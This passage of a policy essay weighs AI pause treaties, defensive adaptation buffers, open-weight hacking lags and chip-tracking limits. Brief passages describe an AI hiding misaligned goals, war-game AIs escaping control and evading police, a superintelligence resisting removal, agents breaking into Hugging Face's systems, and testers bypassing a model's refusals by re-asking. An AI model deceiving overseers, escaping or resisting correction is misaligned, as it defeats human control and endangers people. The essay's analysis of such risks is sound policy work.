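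It is unclear whether they would contain thousands of expert-level systems working together, let alone billions. Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, leaving researchers no quick way to discover their mistake. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if Plan A goes ahead, but defends the plan because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

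The case for waiting is weaker if governments plan to negotiate only when the danger is near. Plan A would need working inspections around the time AI began to automate research, so states would have to do much of the work beforehand, whatever date they chose for the pause.

### Waiting for political will

The best argument that an agreement will come late, whether or not anybody wants it to, may be that the political will for one forms late. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. The players in charge of the United States and China quite often agree to shut down their data centres, frequently after an AI has escaped. Kokotajlo says this happens in a minority of games and is "usually too late".

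Around four of the games ended similarly. The two countries had shut down most data centres and were working out how to proceed safely, though one or both also had a secret project running on a few smuggled chips. A rogue AI was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. The agreement had slowed the secret projects considerably, because they had so few chips, but it had come too late to prevent the AI's escape. The games stopped there for lack of time, so nobody knows whether the players would have recovered.

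These games are weak evidence about real governments. The AI Futures Project wrote the starting scenario and used some of the games in its research for *AI 2027*. The games do suggest that people can imagine presidents taking drastic action that seems impossible beforehand. Kokotajlo compares this with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which became possible only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

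He also thinks policy has already begun to shift. In his account, the Trump administration went quickly from opposing all AI regulation to ordering Anthropic to stop deploying one of its Claude models, because it feared users could get around the safeguards. But that was a domestic decision about an American company, and it required nothing from China.

MIRI's objection to relying on a limited accident applies here. Waiting for a warning works only if the first serious failure is small enough to survive and obvious enough to persuade people.

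### A treaty with a trigger

States could agree early to a treaty that pauses AI development only if the risks later become unacceptable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other drafts and proposes a treaty of this kind, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could order the pause.

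The advantage is that governments could agree to inspections and a procedure for ordering a halt without having to accept a halt before they were convinced of the danger. If the auditors were already at work when the trigger came, much of the lead time would have passed, so a late pause could be quicker to arrange than one that governments began to negotiate after an accident.

Choosing the trigger is difficult because, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, testing AI models is an immature science. A small change to a question's wording can greatly affect a model's score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. They cite a researcher named Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be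 able to help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti suggests looking for tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

That approach assumes that governments have to prove a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaties of their own, want developers to prove that it is safe. The choice could change the date of a pause by years. Governments that had to prove danger would probably act only after somebody had trained a dangerous model, whereas under Miotti and Wasil's rule the pause would begin when developers could no longer prove safety, perhaps well before any model was dangerous.

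The compute threshold for audits would also need frequent revision, because if nobody lowered it in time, auditors would not be present to see the trigger. Existing proposals for international agreements set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and suggested review intervals range from a couple of months to a year.

A pause that depends on testing a finished model comes too late to prevent that model's training, but it can prevent the training of the next one. Guards can still contain the existing model if its weights have not leaked, so audits of information security may matter as much as audits of the models.

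### The growing price of stopping

A state with more advanced AI has more to lose by stopping. Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because companies would publish their research, but it would keep some of its lead in chips. Kokotajlo sees giving up the lead in algorithms as a serious concession that might persuade China to sign. He thinks Chinese leaders probably now believe that waiting helps them, and would become more interested in a deal if they saw they were not catching up. Delay could therefore make China more willing to agree while giving the United States more to concede.

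Another problem with delay is that chip smuggling continues. Kokotajlo points out that China may not know where all the smuggled chips in its territory are. Even if both governments wanted an agreement, China might then be unable to prove that it was complying.

A breakdown of the agreement would become more dangerous over time because the stock of chips keeps growing under Plan A. Forethought compares this stock to dry tinder inside a city that is trying to keep out a fire. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, Forethought calculates that a breakdown in 2033 would lead to an explosion 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries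 would also have enough chips to start one.

Plan A aims to make the growth reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Chips could also stop working unless the rival kept sending permission. If one side broke the deal, both would lose their new chips and return to roughly where they started.

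Forethought doubts that either government would carry this out. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and destroying data centres on which both economies depended. To prevent quick rebuilding, it might also have to accept losing chip factories and robots, and therefore most of the physical economy. Hesitating for a few days could be fatal. Kokotajlo draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same growth, arguing that both countries have more to lose by breaking the deal every year it lasts. But his argument is about the temptation to cheat, while Forethought mainly worries about whether anyone would punish cheating.

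Forethought leans towards capping hardware instead and allowing slow progress in software. If such a deal collapsed, the parties would still need time to build more chips, which makes a sudden race less likely. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable plan, but he prefers to limit software because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computing power. Forethought replies that governments can relax a hardware cap later if they need more chips, but may find it very hard to destroy chips they have already built.

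## The case for using the time to build defences

Some dangerous AI abilities will probably spread through published weights or low-cost imitations, whatever treaty governments sign. Toner argued in April 2025 that governments should use the time before these abilities spread to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive, rather than keep trying to deny access indefinitely.

### From falling costs to adaptation buffers

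Toner accepts most of the case for strict control. AI is improving at programming and scientific research, and sufficiently advanced systems could help people hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons. Some terrorists would certainly try, society cannot reliably stop them at present, and one successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people. She disagrees only with the conclusion that governments must permanently prevent most people from having such models.

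Her reason is that any fixed capability gets cheaper over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years. Training gets cheaper too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

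Bernardi and colleagues think controls on such an ability might one day have to cover individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

During the adaptation buffer, while only a few companies have the ability, governments can prepare for what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching critical infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face and helping them change their practices. Developers could build the abilities of the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers have anything equivalent. Governments could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

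For biosecurity, Toner suggests more screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can refuse to make dangerous sequences. She would also invest in vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, the capacity to produce them quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these lists as a sketch. Many of the measures don't involve AI, so she does not need to assume that defenders with the best models will always beat attackers with older ones, though she thinks this will be true to some extent in some cases.

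She proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of an ability for a limited time. Companies already do this when they keep their best models private, and open equivalents appear months or years later. The Chinese company Z.ai did it on a small scale in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

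The other way is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation can begin before they exist. Toner approves of "uplift trials", in which companies test how much their models help people to make bioweapons. By 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to conclude that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

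She is less confident about very fast progress. She doubts that defenders would keep up if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval. For example, if each defence took 18 months to build and a new threat appeared every six, defenders would always be working on three at once. Even a single threat could arrive too soon or be too hard to defend against.

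Toner is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence could therefore agree with everything she says about misuse and still want a treaty that stops development.

### The case for denying access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the position that Toner answers. It proposes that states treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and buyers would have to report reselling or moving the chips. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could estimate the chip's location and switch it off if it entered a forbidden country.

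Companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think companies could keep out the most capable intelligence services without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. Models would refuse dangerous requests from the public, though a virologist with a legitimate need could apply for fuller access. States would agree never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

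They want a technology to spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if it has dangerous uses. They would restrict technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, which they think includes AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure.

Toner reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely. But the April 2025 version of their paper calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and says it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner herself supports some delay, and she suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation would, if pressed, settle for delaying open releases by a year or two.

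The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their work suggest, but how long the controls are meant to last still affects how intrusive they must be. An 18-month rule need not cover gaming computers if they will take two years to catch up, but a permanent rule eventually must.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues developed an earlier, more general form of the idea in 2024. They describe the harm from an AI system as the last step in a chain: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy tries to change which capabilities people develop or who gets them. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later steps.

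Society can adapt to the threat of an attack on a power grid in three ways. Avoidance makes an attempt less likely, for instance through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps by using AI to find and repair security flaws. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example by giving hospitals backup power and having engineers practise restarting the grid.

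Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, in which governments try both to reduce emissions and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They want adaptation to complement restrictions on AI, not replace them. Like Toner, they recommend releasing powerful models in stages to give society more time. They also apply their framework to loss of control, which Toner does not, although in their example institutions gradually hand more decisions to AI. Their suggested remedies include removing harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, which would be difficult if the system were a superintelligence that resisted removal.

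One definition of resilience is society's capacity to keep repeating three tasks: identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. Researchers and companies have made parts of this more concrete. Government testers now measure how long defenders have before hacking abilities spread. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes, called Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively, that aim to use their models' hacking skills for defence.

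### How long the buffer is

Nobody can directly measure how long it will be before terrorists can carry out a particular attack, so researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of this gap from a research group that compares AI systems across many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and The Decoder reports the result of a similar study by Lyptus Research.

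| Comparison | Lag | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, offensive hacking tasks | 5.7 months | 2026 | The Decoder |
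| Models that run on one gaming chip and the best models of any size | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

For hacking, the buffer is about half a year on any of these measures. It is less clear whether the buffer is shrinking. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. But Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026 is near the top of AISI's newer range. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability has also grown slightly since October 2025, when it was three months.

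AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and some longer exercises, including a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On the network attack, it only matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI did not specially tune the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

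An attempt at the network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled. The models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers could get around this by asking again a few times.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, was only about as good as the closed models of early 2026, so on that estimate defenders still had an advantage from Mythos Preview six months after it appeared. A similar jump by an open-weight developer could remove most of a buffer at once.

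A single benchmark can give a very different impression from the broader indexes. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat two of the leading American closed models. The broader indexes are more informative because a real attacker needs to do more than find flaws.

The lag before a model runs on consumer hardware also matters, because nobody can cut off a person who runs it on their own gaming computer. Access to the largest open-weight models is easier to restrict, since few people own enough chips to run them and a company that rents out chips can cut off a suspicious customer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. This was still the newest such estimate on its list in November 2026, so it may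 be out of date. Small models are also more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Even so, Toner's "couple of years" now looks too long.

None of these figures shows how long the buffer is for biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a laboratory as well as a model.

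### How long defences take

Half a year can be enough to build defences for software that updates easily. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, and Anthropic reports that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla said it fixed 423 security bugs in April after gaining access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months.

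A software fix protects only the people who install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some users are slow to update. But an attacker can often work out the flaw from the fix. Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and without human help it turned eight of them into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a computer.

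Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Every published fix therefore briefly increases the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it, so finding flaws faster helps only if people also install the fixes faster. The blogger jyn, who thinks Project Glasswing and Daybreak are running out of time, says deploying fixes is the hard part that remains.

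Critical infrastructure takes far longer to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues say its software sometimes goes without fixes for years or decades, because some systems can't stop running for updates, some developers have gone out of business, and some equipment works only with a particular old program. Physical damage can also take a long time to repair. For example, a power company may need years to replace a burnt-out transformer. Hendrycks and colleagues give no statistics on how common such delays are, but a six-month buffer would be too short for the worst cases.

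How soon DNA-synthesis screening becomes widespread depends more on governments than on technology. Some suppliers already screen orders or customers, so the technique exists, but a terrorist needs to find only one supplier that does not. Progress of this kind can take years and then be reversed. Toner's model for wider screening was the rules in a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded.

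Past experience gives little reason to expect societies to adapt quickly. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harm was widely understood. They expect AI to be harder to adapt to in some ways, because it changes faster and its part in causing a harm is often less obvious.

Some of Toner's proposals, however, do not depend on finishing the repairs. If a water company cannot replace its old control software within six months, it can at least practise running the plant by hand. A hospital can buy a generator much faster than the electricity industry can secure every substation. Measures to limit damage may be the best use of a short buffer, even though they do not prevent an attack.

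### When attackers have the advantage

MIRI doubts that defensive technology alone would be enough. It could be right if some technologies favour attackers however long defenders have to prepare, or if defenders against other technologies win in the end but suffer a disaster first.

Biology could be an example of the first problem. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a worldwide epidemic while scientists are still developing a treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles. The United States spent heavily on the shield but could not build one that would stop every missile.

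Software is more like the second. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes the hopeful view that thorough AI searches could end a long stalemate: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." This is plausible for Firefox, which has a skilled security team and can update most of its users quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar exception for Google's Chrome browser. Neither example is much evidence that defenders would win at a water plant that uses twenty-year-old software.

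People who work on AI disagree about which case is more typical. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and Delangue says the same tools could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic, considers this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' computers and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

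Toner has a partial reply. Governments can reduce the harm from an attack without making it impossible. Protective equipment, for example, would save lives in an epidemic even if a vaccine took years. She can also point out that permanently denying access to a capability is not a realistic alternative once it has become cheap. If a bioweapon model will run on a gaming computer in three years, the lack of a perfect defence is a reason to start preparing sooner.

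This argument is stronger against Hendrycks and colleagues than against MIRI. Hendrycks and colleagues would let companies develop dangerous models and then try to control who gets them, so the falling costs that Toner describes are a problem for their proposal. If MIRI's halt worked, some dangerous capabilities would never appear, and nobody would need a defence against them. The disagreement therefore depends on whether governments could agree to such a halt in time. MIRI's treaty would also have to rely on defences against capabilities that already exist.

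### What a late treaty could add

A treaty that fails to stop a dangerous capability from appearing could still delay its spread, which is Toner's first way of lengthening the buffer. Even a temporary delay could help. If defenders would otherwise have had only six months to prepare, a control that delayed the spread by a year before collapsing could give them three times as long, even though it would have failed as permanent nonproliferation.

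The simplest form would be an agreement not to publish the weights of certain models until a set time after the first closed model reached the same level of capability. The agreement would need to be international, because GLM, DeepSeek and other leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The Next Web reports that even the American government's voluntary reviews of hacking risk did not appear to cover open models.

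Limits on training could also help. If algorithms improve at the usual estimated rate, cutting the permitted compute to a third would delay developers who obey the limit from reproducing a model by about a year. It would not delay researchers who ignored the limit, or a thief who stole the original weights and so had no need to train a model. Bernardi and colleagues mention that somebody leaked Meta's Llama model online one week after researchers could first request it.

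A treaty that delayed open-weight models by a year could give defenders much more time to install security fixes. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous new level of hacking ability in January, and an open-weight model would match it in July. If defenders spend three months finding the relevant flaws and writing fixes, they have three months left to install them. With the year's delay, they would have 15 months.

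Suppose also that the share of systems without the fixes halves every three months for office computers but every four years for industrial systems. The table shows the share still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives. The last row assumes that a government programme cuts the industrial halving time from four years to two.

| Type of system | Still vulnerable without the delay | Still vulnerable with a one-year delay |
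|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 50% | 3% |
| Industrial systems | 96% | 81% |
| Industrial systems with a government programme | 92% | 65% |

The extra year almost solves the problem for office computers and makes a modest difference to industrial systems. For industrial systems, the delay and the programme achieve much more together than either does alone. The updating rates are invented, but the general pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. A delay helps most where people are already installing fixes quickly, and it would do nothing if governments and companies waited until the last few months to begin.

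A forecast made a year earlier would in theory give operators as much extra time as a one-year delay under a treaty. They could use that time to replace old equipment, train staff and buy generators, but they could not search for flaws with the new model, because it would not exist yet. They might also act more slowly on a prediction than on a demonstration. A treaty therefore has some advantage over forecasting, though a government can pay for forecasts without anyone else's agreement.

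The delay would also hold back defenders, because small companies, universities and hospitals may depend on open-weight models for their own security, as Hugging Face did in July. Bernardi and colleagues note a wider problem with restricting models, which is that removing knowledge of viruses may hinder a terrorist but also hinders students and scientists trying to fight disease. A treaty could reduce the harm from a delay by giving trusted defenders early access to the restricted models, much as Z.ai did with its security partners. Z.ai's two-week delay added less than a tenth to a buffer of six months. A year's delay would be far more useful, but no company is likely to accept one while its competitors are free to publish.

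## How fast the necessary hardware shrinks, and when it becomes too small to find

The cases for an early treaty, a late treaty and better defences all depend on how quickly AI's hardware requirements fall. The examples so far have mostly assumed that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but published estimates range from almost no fall to sixtyfold a year or more. Depending on the rate, governments could have anywhere from months to many years before a dangerous training run fits in a facility too small to find. The size of the smallest facility that inspectors could find is also uncertain, because the usual figure comes from a single piece of open research.

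### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in two main ways. The simpler way is to pick a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. The other is to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on compute and time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that data is scarce for both methods. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy too soon to show long trends.

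The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. It counts only pre-training, the initial stage when a model learns from a large body of text. The newsletter's author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, admits that one of them assumed all companies had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

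Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average value of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

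exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on those twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold annual fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues do not know why the two differ so much.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses the simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. The median fall in the compute needed to reach a level was sixteenfold a year, and the weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. Individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold figure is obviously a fluke of having few models to compare, and it pulls the average up.

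Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped produce the sixfold estimate, objected that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and still got a median of sixteenfold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that criticism. Shah prefers the median because outliers affect it less, but he agrees that threefold is too low for the kind of progress Scher was measuring.

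Scher's overall estimate, after considering other studies, is twentyfold a year. He and his colleagues had assumed a threefold annual fall when they drafted MIRI's treaty. At twentyfold, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would fall below the draft's limit in about two years and four months, compared with about six years at threefold.

The most recent estimate is much lower, but it mostly measures improvements in inference. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into an annual improvement of about two and a half times. He emphasizes inference because he wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

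| Source | What it measures | Central estimate of annual improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, leaving out models known to have learned from larger ones | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× around Scher's overall view of 20× |
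| Epoch AI newsletter | All stages of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The ranges overlap so much that the studies do not really contradict one another, but they make it hard to defend planning on exactly threefold. That figure was a reasonable summary of pre-training up to 2023, but it leaves out the later stages of training that have since become important. All the estimates may also be somewhat too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

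### Why catching up is faster

Scher's figures are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce a capability with less compute after someone first achieves it. Frontier progress, which is harder to measure, is how much algorithmic advances improve the best system anyone could build with a given amount of compute.

Developers who are catching up can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one, which usually takes far less compute than learning the same things from scratch. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, and needed only 3 per cent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Developers who are catching up also know that the goal is achievable, and the leader's methods may have leaked or been published.

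Part of the apparent speed comes from how researchers measure it. They start from the first model to reach a capability level, which may have used much more compute than necessary. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, a drop too large to be explained by a week of progress in algorithms.

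Newer models also often reach a high score by doing more computation for each answer. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because its answers were much longer. Scher thinks this hardly matters for catastrophic risks, since even a long computation is cheap compared with the budgets of many dangerous groups. It would matter more to a secret project that needed millions of long answers from a small number of chips.

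Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher considers that unprincipled, because developers will use existing models to train new ones. For a treaty, whether to count distilled models depends on when it starts. If a company has already trained a dangerous model and others can use it or obtain its weights, they can distil it, and a rate of sixteenfold or more is plausible. If the treaty starts early enough to prevent anyone from training the first dangerous model, it makes sense to leave distilled models out, because there will be no dangerous model to distil.

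### Capabilities nobody has reached

Catch-up rates therefore probably overstate how fast the hardware needed for the first dangerous system will shrink. Distillation reduces the compute needed to approach the teacher model's level, but it does not by itself let developers surpass the teacher. Today's models could still give some help towards a new capability, by writing training data or assisting with research.

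Slower progress would not make it easier to predict when the necessary hardware will become too small to find. Researchers can plot how much compute developers have needed to match GPT-4 because many have matched it, but they can't do this for a capability that nobody has reached. The number of chips it requires might fall from a million to 50,000 without anyone knowing either number.

Past averages could also mislead because some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the LSTM, an older design, needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If future improvements follow this pattern, the compute needed to train a very advanced system could fall quickly at first and then more slowly as the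 necessary training run gets smaller. However, the experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for runs of the size that a treaty would control.

### Cheaper chips

Better chips reduce the money, space and electricity needed for a training run, though the run still needs the same number of H100-equivalents. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the amount of computing that a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades. If that continued, the price of the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $66,000 in 2030.

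Because the two trends multiply, threefold algorithmic progress would cut the hardware cost of training a system of fixed ability by a factor of four and a half each year, and sixfold progress would cut it by a factor of nine. Spending has also grown, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year.

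More efficient chips also allow more computing to go undetected, because satellites and electricity records show a facility's heat and power use, not its computing capacity. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. If later chips did twice as much computing with the same electricity, a 10-megawatt data centre would have the computing capacity of 20,000 H100s.

### Training at several sites

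Large training runs usually use chips with very fast connections to one another, so in practice the chips are placed close together. Distributed training uses methods that need less communication, so chips at distant sites can work on the same model. This is a problem for any treaty that regulates clusters by size, because many small clusters could together train a model that none of them could train alone.

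Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention that several data centres with 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, and each would be half the size that open research can reliably find. They conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, and that governments should mainly track the chips themselves rather than count on discovering secret buildings.

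The workable size may have fallen since then. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper from August, Barnett (2026) reports that leading AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient methods of distributed training. He does not estimate how small the sites could be. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but accepts that a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

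Spreading a project over many sites also gives inspectors more chances to catch the cheat. If they had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of twenty sites, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. The project would still need 100,000 chips that the authorities had lost track of. Distributed training thus weakens the search for large buildings much more than the tracking of chips.

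### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before controls on monitored or new chips do, because inspectors have much less information about hidden chips. Inspectors know where every monitored chip is, and if they can't tell what it is doing, they can cut off its power. They also know which factories make new chips. But to find hidden chips, they have to search for a building without knowing whether it exists.

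As the compute needed for a violation falls, more people could cheat, so the first two tasks get more expensive, but inspectors can still do them in much the same way. The search gets harder, because smaller facilities give off less heat and employ fewer people who might talk, and because there are far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. These counts include only buildings that people openly call data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

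The search for hidden chips matters most on the day an agreement starts. If inspectors can track every new chip from then on, nobody can add to the hidden stock, so inspectors only have to find chips bought before that day.

Inspectors should also search for clusters that are still too small to be dangerous when the agreement starts. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips at that point and that inspectors miss a cluster of 10,000. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, the cluster would be large enough after about two years, even if its owner acquired no more chips.

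### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Public sources identify the companies that own 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to owners in China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million untraced chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of a secret cluster, but it is very loose because the missing chips probably have many owners in many countries.

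It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue, which covers only the largest data centres and relies on public information, gives the locations of about 15 per cent of the world's chips. Governments could locate many more by demanding sales records and declarations. The AI Futures Project assumes that sort of access when it estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of chips. Even then, the missing 1.5 per cent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000.

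### The limit of about 10,000 chips

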